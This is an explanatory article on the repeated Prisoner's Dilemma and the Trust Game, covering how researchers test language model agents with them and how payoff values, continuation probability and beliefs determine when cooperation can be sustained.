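# The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game as tests of language model agents, and the role of the payoff matrix

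## What are the two games, and how does a language model play them?

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game are two-player games that economists, psychologists and biologists use to study cooperation. In both games, two players who cooperate end up better off than two who do not, yet a player who cares only about their own payoff has a reason not to cooperate. Since at least 2023, researchers have also given these games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, do so because models increasingly work as agents that deal with other agents, whose goals may differ from theirs, and failing to cooperate with those agents is a safety risk. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) instead tests whether models play as people do and could therefore replace human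 participants in experiments.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect before seeing the other's choice. A payoff matrix gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses the values from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, as do many other studies. In each cell, player 1's points come first.

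| | If player 2 cooperates | If player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **If player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **If player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have standard names. T, the temptation (5), is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. R, the reward (3), goes to each player when both cooperate. P, the punishment (1), goes to each player when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff (0), goes to a player who cooperates with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers who repeat the game usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which holds here (6 > 5). Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating every time. Here, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, while steady cooperation earns 3.

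Defecting is the dominant action, meaning that it earns a player more points whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator it earns 5 instead of 3, and against a defector 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Two players who each follow their own interest get 1 point each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

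### Repetition and the last round

In early 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation ran the first Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. They had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the two often cooperated. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, and Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah devoted a book to the game in 1965. John Nash, for whom the Nash equilibrium is named, commented on the RAND experiment at the time. He already distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from open-ended ones, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

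In a repeated game, the players face the same matrix, called the stage game, in every round and add up their points. Even a selfish player can have a reason to cooperate, because defecting in one round may lose the other player's cooperation in later rounds. This is called direct reciprocity. The incentive depends on how likely another round is, so many studies set a continuation probability, δ, the chance after each round that another follows. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, which means five rounds on average, since the expected length is 1/(1 − δ). Pal and colleagues instead give their models the stopping probability, 1 − δ. The δ needed to make cooperation worthwhile depends on the four payoffs.

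Players lose this reason to cooperate when they know which round is last. If both know that the game has exactly ten rounds, they have no future cooperation to protect in round 10, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Both can foresee this in round 9, and since nothing they do then will change round 10, they defect in round 9 as well. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so they defect from round 1.

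Some steps of the backward induction argument need fewer assumptions than others. Pal and colleagues point out that defecting in the last round is best regardless of what a player believes about the opponent. Defecting in round 1 makes sense only for a player who expects the opponent to reason through the whole chain and to expect the same in return. People do not seem to play that way. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they treat long games of known length much like open-ended ones until the final few rounds.

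Experimenters therefore have to decide what to tell a model about the length of the game. In *Skill Issue* (2026), the prompt specifies ten rounds. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), every game lasts thirty rounds, but the prompt mentions only a good chance that the game will continue, so the model cannot reason backward from a known last round.

### Six strategies

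A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that picks an action in every possible situation. The simplest rules that react to an opponent are memory-one strategies, which depend only on the outcome of the last round. Five entries fully describe such a strategy: the player's action in round 1 and its action after each of the four possible outcomes. Pal and colleagues list the best-known ones in this form. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and the player's own last action comes first, so "after CD" means after the player cooperated and the opponent defected.

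| Strategy | Rule | Round 1 | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates whatever happens. | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | Defects whatever happens. | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last action. | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for good. | C | C | D | D | D |
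| Win-stay lose-shift | Repeats its last action after earning T or R and switches after P or S. | C | C | D | D | C |
| Forgiver | Defects only if the opponent has just exploited it. | C | C | D | C | C |

Five of the six rules start by cooperating, and cooperate again after any round in which both players cooperated. Any two of those five will therefore cooperate for ever if nobody makes a mistake. A cooperation rate (the share of decisions in which a player cooperates) of 100 per cent does not show which rule a player follows, because the five lead to different choices only after somebody defects.

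Over ten rounds against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat loses the first round and then defects too, so it ends with 9 points and the defector with 14. Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift both return to cooperation after each round of mutual defection, so the opponent exploits them every second round. They end with 5 points and the defector with 30. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation would also have given the defector 30 points, so it has little reason to start cooperating with either strategy.

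Tit-for-tat became famous through Axelrod's tournaments. He invited game theorists to submit programs and matched every program with every other over many rounds. Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, scored highest. It won again in a second tournament with more than sixty entries, although the entrants had all seen the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to the fact that it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives quickly and is easy for an opponent to read. Tit-for-tat is not the best strategy in general, because how well a strategy does depends on the strategies it plays against. Against programs that ignore previous moves, for example, always defecting would win.

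### The Trust Game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed the Trust Game as a one-off investment between strangers. The investor and the trustee each start with 10 dollars. The investor sends the trustee any amount x from 0 to 10 dollars. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee then chooses an amount y to send back. The investor ends with 10 − x + y dollars and the trustee with 10 + 3x − y.

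Suppose the investor sends 6 dollars and keeps 4. The 6 dollars become 18, so the trustee holds 28. If the trustee returns 9, the investor finishes with 13 and the trustee with 19. Both gain, and together they hold 32 dollars instead of the original 20. If the trustee returns nothing, the investor finishes with 4 and the trustee with 28.

Backward induction works here within a single round because the players move one after the other. The trustee moves last and loses every dollar they return, so a selfish trustee returns nothing. An investor who foresees this sends nothing, and both stay at $10. But 30 of the 32 investors in the original experiment sent money, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the study. On average they sent $5.16 and got $4.56 back, 60 cents short of breaking even.

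Some studies use different rules for the Trust Game. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, give the 10 dollars only to the investor. In the round above, the same return would then leave the trustee with 9 dollars and the investor with 13. Tewolde and colleagues give each player only two options, have the trustee choose without seeing what the investor did, and use a multiplier of 4. Amounts and cooperation rates from these versions are not directly comparable.

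### How a model plays

A language model only takes in and produces text, so a small program has to run the game. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) lists the steps: the program builds a prompt, queries the model, parses the reply and updates the payoffs. Then it builds the next prompt, which includes the new result.

Pal and colleagues use a short, typical prompt. It first places the model in an interaction with another agent over several rounds, then gives the two options, L and R, and one sentence for each cell of the payoff matrix. The next line defines the final reward as the total number of points over all rounds, which is the goal or something close to one. The prompt then lists both players' choices and points from the previous round and ends by asking for a single character, L or R, without explanation.

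Each of these parts, including the history, involves a choice that can affect the result. A model accessed through a programming interface generally keeps no memory between calls, so it can use only the history that the program sends. Pal and colleagues send the last round in their main experiment, Tewolde and colleagues send the last three, and *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* sends the last ten. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) sends the earlier turns as chat messages.

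Studies also differ in the goal they give the players. Tewolde and colleagues instruct each model to maximise its own points. In *Skill Issue*, the player with the higher total wins. This changes the game for a player who cares only about winning, because ten rounds of mutual cooperation earn each player 30 points and produce a draw.

Prompts also differ in how they label the game and its actions. Those in *Skill Issue* and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* name the Prisoner's Dilemma outright, which may lead a model to answer from descriptions of the game that probably appear many times in its training text. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* replaces the names of the two actions with colours for that reason, and Tewolde and colleagues use neutral tags such as A1.

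Parsing can bias the data. The program searches the model's reply for a valid action and sometimes finds none. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the program then asks once more and records a defection if the second reply has no valid action either. A model that rambles or refuses to answer would therefore look selfish. In the Trust Game, the reply is a sum of money, and Xie and colleagues report how often each model names an amount that the investor actually has. Most of their models rarely failed to do this, but the smallest Llama model was the exception.

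The same model can give different replies to the same prompt, so researchers repeat it. Pal and colleagues do so fifty times per situation. Tewolde and colleagues let a model answer with probabilities for its actions, then make the random draw themselves. They also run every repeated game for fifteen rounds, rather than ending it at random, and weight each round by the probability that play would have reached it. With δ at 0.8, the tenth round has about 13 per cent of the weight of the first.

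### Who sits on the other side

How to interpret a result depends on the opponent. When the opponent is a fixed program, researchers know its rule and can work out the best reply. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* uses tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and a program that picks at random. A model that cooperates throughout gives up 2 points a round against always cooperate, but it could hardly do better against tit-for-tat in a long open-ended game. A scripted opponent can also create situations that never arise when both players cooperate. Akata and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), matched GPT-4 with a program that defected once and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, as the grim trigger strategy would.

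When a model plays a copy of itself, the two players tend to share habits, so steady cooperation is weak evidence of how the model would treat an unfamiliar opponent. Matches between different models are better evidence. Tewolde and colleagues run every possible pairing of six models. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, models and classical strategies compete in one tournament, much like the one Axelrod ran with computer programs.

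Pal and colleagues, who survey the earlier work, find that models mostly play against other models or simple programs, and less often against people in live games. Two cheaper designs are easy to confuse with live play. Xie and colleagues vary whether the prompt describes the partner as a human or a language model, but no person takes part. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compares the models' choices with data from earlier human experiments, so the models and people never interact.

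A model can also be tested without an opponent. In their main experiment, Pal and colleagues describe the previous round to the model and ask for its next move. They do this for each of the four possible outcomes and also ask for an opening move, and the answers give the five entries of a memory-one strategy. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, played the strategy called Forgiver. It defected in all fifty trials in which the other agent had just exploited it, and cooperated in all fifty trials of every other situation. The researchers can use the five entries to calculate how the model would fare against any opponent, provided that it behaves in a real sequence of rounds as it does when given a description of a single round.

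## How does the Trust Game differ from the Prisoner's Dilemma?

The two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma are interchangeable, and each can exploit the other. In the Trust Game, only the investor puts money at risk, and the trustee then decides whether the investor gains or loses.

*Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) connects this structure to the sociologist James Coleman's four conditions for a trust situation. The investor acts voluntarily. The trustee responds later. The trustee can honour or abuse trust only if the investor has shown some. An investor whose trust is abused ends up worse off than one who never trusted. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, there is no time lag between moves, and a player can defect whether or not the other cooperates.

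The table compares the Prisoner's Dilemma with the original Trust Game and with the simultaneous version that Tewolde and colleagues use.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Original Trust Game | Simultaneous Trust Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Roles** | Identical | Investor and trustee | Investor and trustee |
| **Order of moves** | Both at once | Investor first | Both at once |
| **Options** | Two each | A range of amounts | Two each |
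| **Who risks a loss by cooperating** | Both players equally | The investor | Both, but the investor risks more |

### Dominance and prediction

Tewolde and colleagues use the following payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The number in brackets is the total for both players.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 (4) | 0, 3 (3) |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 (3) | 1, 1 (2) |

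In their Trust Game, the investor's payoff comes first.

| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor invests** | 10, 10 (20) | 0, 20 (20) |
| **Investor holds back** | 6, 2 (8) | 4, 4 (8) |

The Trust Game's payoffs come from a simple scenario. An investor has entrusted 1 dollar to a trustee and must decide whether to add another 4. The trustee's business quadruples the money it receives. Without knowing the investor's choice, the trustee decides whether to split the proceeds equally or keep them. If the investor adds the 4 dollars, the total of 5 becomes 20, and the players end with 10 each if the trustee splits it, or 0 for the investor and 20 for the trustee if not. If the investor adds nothing, they still have their 4 dollars, and the first dollar becomes 4. Splitting the proceeds then leaves the investor with 6 and the trustee with 2.

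In this Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. In a single game, a player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever they expect the other player to do. The trustee in the Trust Game also has a dominant action, which is to keep the money. Keeping it earns 20 instead of 10 if the investor invested, and 4 instead of 2 if not.

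The investor has no dominant action, so they have to predict the trustee's choice. Investing is better if the trustee shares (10 points instead of 6), and holding back is better if the trustee keeps (4 instead of 0). An investor who expects the trustee to be selfish can rule out sharing, and so does better by holding back. Game theorists call this two-step argument iterated dominance. It leads to the game's only Nash equilibrium, in which each player gets 4 points, just as mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

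An investor may also be unsure whether the trustee will share. If the trustee shares with probability q, investing earns 10q on average and holding back earns 6q + 4(1 − q), which is 4 + 2q. Investing earns more on average when q is above one half, so even a completely selfish investor should invest if they think the trustee is more likely to share than not.

If researchers tell a model to maximise its own points and it cooperates in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, it has failed to follow the instruction. Investing in the Trust Game is not necessarily a failure, because the model may predict that its partner will return more than the model invested.

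### What each move adds to the total

In the two matrices, the players' choices affect their combined payoff differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total is 4 when both players cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does, so each player's cooperation adds 1 point. In the Trust Game, the total is 20 if the investor invests and 8 if not. The trustee's choice only changes how the players divide the money.

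The original Trust Game works the same way. Both players start with 10 dollars. If the investor sends x dollars, they end with 20 + 2x dollars between them, whatever the trustee returns. The trustee's choice does affect the total in an earlier trust game by the economist David Kreps, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe. In that game, both players get nothing if the investor refuses and 10 dollars each if the trustee honours the trust. If the trustee abuses it, the investor loses 5 dollars and the trustee gets 15, which lowers the total from 20 dollars to 10.

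Average payoff is a good measure of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix but a misleading one in the Trust Game matrix. To compare games, Tewolde and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that a player gets 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average of the two players' rescaled payoffs equals the share of cooperative moves, so it is 0.5 if one of them cooperates. In a single round of the Trust Game, the average is 1 whenever the investor invests and 0 whenever the investor holds back, so a group of models would get a perfect score if every investor invested and every trustee kept everything.

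A single model's average has the opposite problem, because a trustee earns twice as much by exploiting an investor as by sharing. Repetition reduces both problems if investors invest less after a trustee acts selfishly, because the selfishness then lowers later payoffs. Reporting separately how often investors invest and how often trustees share avoids both problems.

### Greed, fear and generosity

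A player may defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma out of greed, to earn T instead of R from a cooperator, or out of fear, to avoid S when the other player defects. In the matrix above, defecting gains 1 point in either case. With Axelrod's values of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. An observer cannot tell from a single defection which motive the player had.

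The Trust Game largely separates fear from greed. A selfish investor does better by investing if the trustee will share, so such an investor holds back only out of fear that the trustee won't. In the original game, the trustee already knows what the investor sent and has nothing to fear, so keeping the money points to greed.

A model that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, invests in the Trust Game and exploits the investor when it is the trustee is not necessarily inconsistent, because the same generous preferences can produce all three choices. Suppose a player values each point the other player gets at 0.6 of a point of their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they would cooperate, because they give up 1 point to provide 2, which they value at 1.2. As an investor, they would invest even if they were certain of getting nothing back, because their 4 dollars give the trustee another 16. As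 a trustee, they would keep everything, because each dollar they return is worth only 60 cents to them.

### Separating trust from generosity

An investor who sends money may expect some of it back or may just be generous. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, therefore counts a transfer as trust only if it is larger than what the investor would send if nothing could be returned. Likewise, a trustee shows reciprocity only by returning more than they would have given to someone who had done nothing for them.

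Cox tested this with three groups of students at the University of Arizona. The first group played the original Trust Game. In the second, the trustee made no decision, so whatever the investor sent was a gift, which was tripled. Economists call this a dictator game because one player alone determines the outcome. In the third, the investor made no decision. Cox gave each pair the amounts that a pair in the original game had held after the investor's transfer, and the trustee could then give money to the investor. These trustees faced the same division of money as those in the original game but had no favour to repay.

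| | Trust Game | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| **Average amount the investor sent** | $5.97 | $3.63 |
| **Average amount the trustee returned** | $4.94 | $2.06 |

When no return was possible, 19 of 30 investors still sent money, and the average across all 30 was 61 per cent of the average in the Trust Game. Cox takes the difference of $2.34 as evidence of trust, and all three of his statistical tests support it. His evidence of reciprocity is weaker, because the difference of $2.88 in the trustees' average is significant but a comparison of the full distributions found no significant difference.

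*Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) concludes from this experiment and a similar one that expectations and reciprocity explain only relatively small fractions of the money players gave. This fits Cox's investors better than his trustees, who gave less than half as much when they had no favour to repay.

Cox's method assumes that people have the same preferences in all three games. One referee objected that each game might bring a different fairness norm to mind, in which case the differences would not isolate trust or reciprocity. Another limitation is that different people played each game. Researchers can avoid this with language models by giving the same model both versions in separate calls, so that neither affects the other. The objection about norms still applies, because the two prompts describe different situations.

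Xie and colleagues ran the dictator control on language models. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 in the Trust Game, more than Cox's participants did, but it also sent $6.30 when the other player could return nothing. Only 60 cents of its average transfer depended on the possibility of a return, compared with $2.34 for the people. GPT-4 would have seemed more trusting than Cox's participants if the Trust Game had been the only test.

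The same control works with two options. EconPort's *Dictator Controls for Trust Game* describes one in which the investor can either give both players 5 dollars or give the other player 20 dollars and keep nothing. For the Trust Game matrix of Tewolde and colleagues, the equivalent choice would be between (4, 4) and (0, 20). A model that picks (0, 20) would probably invest whether or not it trusted the trustee.

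### Separating trust from risk

Investing is also a gamble, so a cautious investor might hold back even from a fairly trustworthy partner. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) compared a trust decision with a lottery that had the same payoffs. The investor could choose a certain 10 dollars for each player, or take a risk that ended with either 15 dollars each or 8 for the investor and 22 for the partner.

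The researchers asked each investor for the lowest probability of the good outcome at which they would take the risk, rather than for a yes or no. Someone who cared only about their average earnings would accept any probability above 2/7, or about 29 per cent, because 8 + 7 × 2/7 = 10.

The average answer was 54 per cent when the partner decided the outcome. It was 32 per cent when a random draw decided it and a passive partner still received the second payoff, and 37 per cent when there was a random draw and no partner. People demanded much better odds from another person than from chance. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to a betrayal cost, meaning that being betrayed is unpleasant beyond the loss of money. They acknowledge that a dislike of giving up control could produce the same pattern. *Betrayal Aversion*, a later study by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, found a similar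 reluctance to depend on other people in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman.

A refusal to invest can come from low expectations of the trustee, caution about any gamble, or a specific dislike of relying on someone else. Xie and colleagues also adapted these tasks for language models. A model's refusal is weak evidence of what it expects from the trustee unless it is compared with the model's choices in these tasks.

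### Trust and trustworthiness

The investor's transfer measures trust, though imperfectly, and the trustee's response measures trustworthiness. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, define trustworthiness as the return ratio, the amount returned divided by the amount the trustee received. A trustee who receives 18 dollars and returns 9 has a return ratio of 0.5. If the transfer is tripled before the trustee receives it, the investor breaks even at a ratio of one third. The human average, which Yan and colleagues take from a meta-analysis, is only slightly higher, at 0.372.

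Yan and colleagues focus on trustworthiness because people who delegate a task to a language model usually put the model in the trustee's position. In their main experiment, however, each model predicts what share of the money another player will return. An investor needs this kind of belief, but a model could expect little from others and still return a lot itself. They partly address this with a further test in which the model plays the trustee and chooses how much to return. The beliefs they measured predicted GPT-4.1's choices slightly better than the human distribution did.

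### Simultaneous and binary versions

Making the Trust Game simultaneous leaves the prediction for selfish players unchanged, but it changes how to interpret the trustee's choice. Reciprocity, in Cox's sense, means returning a generous act, and a trustee who cannot see the investor's move has no particular act to return. Sharing may then reflect general generosity or a guess that the investor has invested. It is also risky, because a trustee who shares with an investor who held back gets 2 dollars instead of 4. If the game is repeated and both players see the results, the trustee can respond to each of the investor's moves, but only in the next round.

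The investor and trustee can decide at the same time without losing the Trust Game's original structure. While investors were making their decisions, Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked trustees what they would do if the investor took the risk. A trustee's answer counted only if the investor took the risk. This keeps Coleman's condition that a trustee can abuse trust only if the investor has shown it. In the version by Tewolde and colleagues, however, the trustee's choice affects the payoffs even if the investor holds back.

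This also changes how confident the investor needs to be. Suppose the trustee could see the investor's move and never shared with an investor who held back. Holding back would then always earn 4 dollars, and investing would be worthwhile if there were a more than 40 per cent chance that the trustee would reward it. In the simultaneous game, the threshold is 50 per cent, because an investor who holds back may still receive a share of the first dollar's proceeds. A selfish investor who saw a 45 per cent chance of sharing would therefore invest in the sequential game but hold back in the simultaneous one.

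Reducing the game to two options discards information about how much players trust and repay each other. Of the 32 investors in Cox's Trust Game, 6 sent nothing, 7 sent exactly 5 dollars and 13 sent all 10. In a binary game, those who sent half would have to send either nothing or everything. Of the trustees who received 30 dollars, four returned nothing, three returned exactly 20 and one returned a single dollar. If trustees can only "share" or "keep", the researcher decides in advance how much counts as sharing.

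Binary games make it easy to calculate dominant actions and to compare the Trust Game with the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their investment rates depend heavily on the payoffs. To invest, a selfish, risk-neutral investor needs at least a 29 per cent chance of a good outcome in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, 33 per cent in Kreps's and 50 per cent in the simultaneous game. A model with the same preferences that expected 40 per cent of trustees to be trustworthy should therefore invest in the first two games but not in the simultaneous one.

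## Which features of a payoff matrix make cooperation easier or harder to sustain?

The thresholds of 29, 33 and 50 per cent apply when two people play a game once. In a repeated game, a player also weighs an immediate gain against losses in later rounds, so how easily cooperation is sustained depends on the continuation probability, δ, as well as the payoffs.

### The critical continuation probability

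Suppose the other player follows grim trigger, cooperating until the first defection and defecting for good afterwards. A player who always cooperates then earns R in every round. Each further round happens only with probability δ, so the expected total is R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects in round 1 earns T once. After that the other player always defects, so the best available payoff is P per round, and the expected total is T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

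R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the critical continuation probability. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not change it, because a player who has cooperated so far faces the same comparison in every round.

For Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the critical value is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. For the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Tewolde and colleagues use, it is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), which is also 0.5. Raising R from 3 to 4 in Axelrod's matrix would lower the critical value to 0.25, because mutual cooperation would yield more and defection would gain less. Raising P from 1 to 2 would increase it to two thirds, because the punishment for defection would be milder.

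No strategy punishes a defection more severely than grim trigger, so no other strategy can sustain cooperation at a lower δ. Tit-for-tat sometimes needs a higher δ, because a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating against it, earning T in one round and S in the next. With Axelrod's payoffs, alternating earns more than steady cooperation unless δ is at least two thirds.

Above the critical value, selfish players can sustain cooperation, but they may not do so, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If both players always defect, neither gains by changing strategy alone, however likely another round is.

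### How confident a player has to be

The derivation assumes that a player knows the other follows grim trigger. The sucker's payoff, S, does not appear in the formula because a player who is sure the other will cooperate does not risk receiving it. In practice, a player has to guess what the other will do.

Suppose the other player follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. The table shows a player's expected total points for both matrices at δ = 0.8.

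| Payoffs | Player's own strategy | Other player follows grim trigger | Other player always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5, 3, 1, 0** | Grim trigger | 15 | 4 |
| | Always defect | 9 | 5 |
| **3, 2, 1, 0** | Grim trigger | 10 | 4 |
| | Always defect | 7 | 5 |

With Axelrod's payoffs, grim trigger earns 6 points more than always defecting if the other player also follows grim trigger, and 1 point less if the other player always defects. If p is the probability that the other player follows grim trigger, the two strategies do equally well when 6p = 1 − p, or p = 1/7. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the gain falls to 3 points and the loss is still 1, so the threshold rises to 1/4. Cooperation is therefore riskier in the second game, although the critical δ is the same in both. A player who puts the chance of meeting a grim trigger player at 20 per cent should cooperate in the first game and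 defect in the second.

In general, let G be the gain from lasting cooperation over defecting against grim trigger:

G = R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ).

The belief threshold is then

p* = (P − S)/(P − S + G).

At the critical δ, G is zero and the threshold is 1, so a player has a reason to defect unless they are certain the other will cooperate. As δ rises above this value, G grows and the threshold falls towards zero. Tit-for-tat gives the same threshold as grim trigger because the two strategies behave identically in all the matches in the table.

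Experimenters can also remove this uncertainty. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, the critical δ is 0.5 and people play against a robot that they know follows grim trigger, so they only have to weigh a present gain against future rewards.

### Greed, fear and the cooperation index

In the payoff matrix, greed is T − R and fear is P − S. Together with R − P, the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, they add up to the whole range of payoffs:

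T − S = (T − R) + (R − P) + (P − S).

Rapoport and Chammah's cooperation index is the share of this range that comes from mutual cooperation:

K = (R − P)/(T − S).

It lies between 0 and 1, and higher values favour cooperation. Greed and fear lower it equally, but of the two, only greed affects the critical δ. The next table starts from Axelrod's matrix and changes one payoff at a time, using δ = 0.8 to calculate the belief threshold.

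| T, R, P, S | Greed | Fear | Critical δ | Belief threshold | Index K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5, 3, 1, 0** | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1/7 | 0.40 |
| **4, 3, 1, 0** | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| **5, 3, 1, −1** | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1/4 | 0.33 |
| **3, 2, 1, 0** | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1/4 | 0.33 |

The last matrix, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, has less greed than Axelrod's and the same fear in points, yet cooperation is harder to establish. Mutual cooperation adds only 1 point over mutual defection instead of 2, and greed and fear matter relative to that benefit. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, therefore divide both by R − P before comparing experiments. On this scale, greed is 1 in both matrices, but fear is 0.5 in Axelrod's and 1 in the last one.

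The index K does not include δ, but it is closely related to the belief threshold p*. A player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect is indifferent between the two strategies when p* is one half. This happens when G = P − S, which simplifies to δ = 1 − K. Economists call cooperation risk dominant when δ is at least this high. This minimum δ is 0.6 for Axelrod's payoffs and two thirds for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

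Many experiments change greed and fear at the same time. Pal and colleagues use payoffs of T = 10 + x, R = 10, P = x and S = 0, so greed and fear both equal x. The critical δ is x/10, which rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as x goes from 1 to 9. A model that cooperates less as x grows, as several in their study did, could be responding to greed, fear or both. To separate the two, an experimenter can change only T, which affects greed, or only S, which affects fear.

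### Thresholds in the repeated Trust Game

The roles in the Trust Game need separate thresholds. Suppose that in each round the trustee receives a sum M, which is the investor's transfer after multiplication, and returns a share q of it. If the trustee ever returns less, the investor never invests again. A trustee who keeps to the arrangement earns (1 − q)M per round, or (1 − q)M/(1 − δ) in expectation. Breaking it is most profitable if the trustee keeps the whole sum, which brings M once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the arrangement is at least as good if

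(1 − q)M/(1 − δ) ≥ M,

which simplifies to δ ≥ q. The trustee's critical δ is simply the share they return. Any fixed amount the trustee receives at the start of each round cancels out, because they get it either way.

If the trustee returns a share q of the multiplied amount, an investor who sends 1 dollar gets back q times the multiplier, m, and gains only if q > 1/m. Selfish players can therefore sustain repeated investment only if q is above 1/m and no higher than δ. With the usual multiplier of 3 and δ = 0.8, q can be anything above one third, up to 0.8.

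In the example from the first section, the trustee returned half of $18. A trustee who does this every round keeps $9 per round, or $45 over an expected five rounds, but would keep only $18 by returning nothing in the first round and ending the arrangement. At a return share of 0.8, the trustee would keep $3.60 per round, or $18 over five rounds, and would be indifferent between the two options. A larger return share makes investing more attractive but gives the trustee a stronger reason to stop cooperating. A larger multiplier helps the investor without changing the share at which the trustee becomes indifferent.

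In the simultaneous Trust Game of Tewolde and colleagues, mutual cooperation gives each player 10 points. A trustee who keeps the money gets 20 once and then 4 per round after cooperation collapses. The Prisoner's Dilemma formula gives a critical δ of (20 − 10)/(20 − 4), or 0.625. Because the trustee shares half of the proceeds, the threshold would be 0.5 if the trustee earned nothing after the collapse. It is higher because the trustee still earns 4 points a round from the first dollar when the investor holds back, and so loses less when the investor stops trusting.

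The investor has no critical δ, because a trustee who shares leaves the investor with no temptation to hold back.

Each role also has a belief threshold here. Suppose δ is 0.8 and each player thinks the other either cooperates until someone stops or never cooperates. Against a cooperative trustee, the investor expects 50 points from investing and 22 from always holding back. Against a selfish trustee, the totals are 16 and 20. Investing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a cooperative trustee is at least 4/32, or one eighth, compared with one half in a single game. The trustee could gain 14 points or lose 2, so the trustee's threshold is also one eighth.

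The corresponding Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, has a lower critical δ (0.5) but a higher belief threshold (0.25) than the Trust Game. A player can therefore need less confidence in the other player to start cooperating in the Trust Game, even though cooperation there requires the game to have a longer expected length.

### Why changing the units makes no difference

Suppose a researcher multiplies every payoff by the same positive number a and then adds the same number b. Each payoff u becomes au + b. The difference between two payoffs, such as T − R, becomes

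(aT + b) − (aR + b) = a(T − R).

The constant b cancels in every payoff difference, and the difference is multiplied by a. The critical δ is one difference divided by another, so a cancels too, as it does in K. The belief threshold p* depends on P − S and on G, which equals (R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − P). Both are multiplied by a, so p* doesn't change. The same holds for the Trust Game matrix, where each role's threshold depends only on that role's payoffs.

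The result holds for every strategy in the repeated game, including those with longer memories. Multiplying the payoffs by a multiplies every strategy's expected total by a. Adding b to each payoff raises every total by b/(1 − δ), because no player can affect the number of rounds. The ranking of strategies therefore stays the same.

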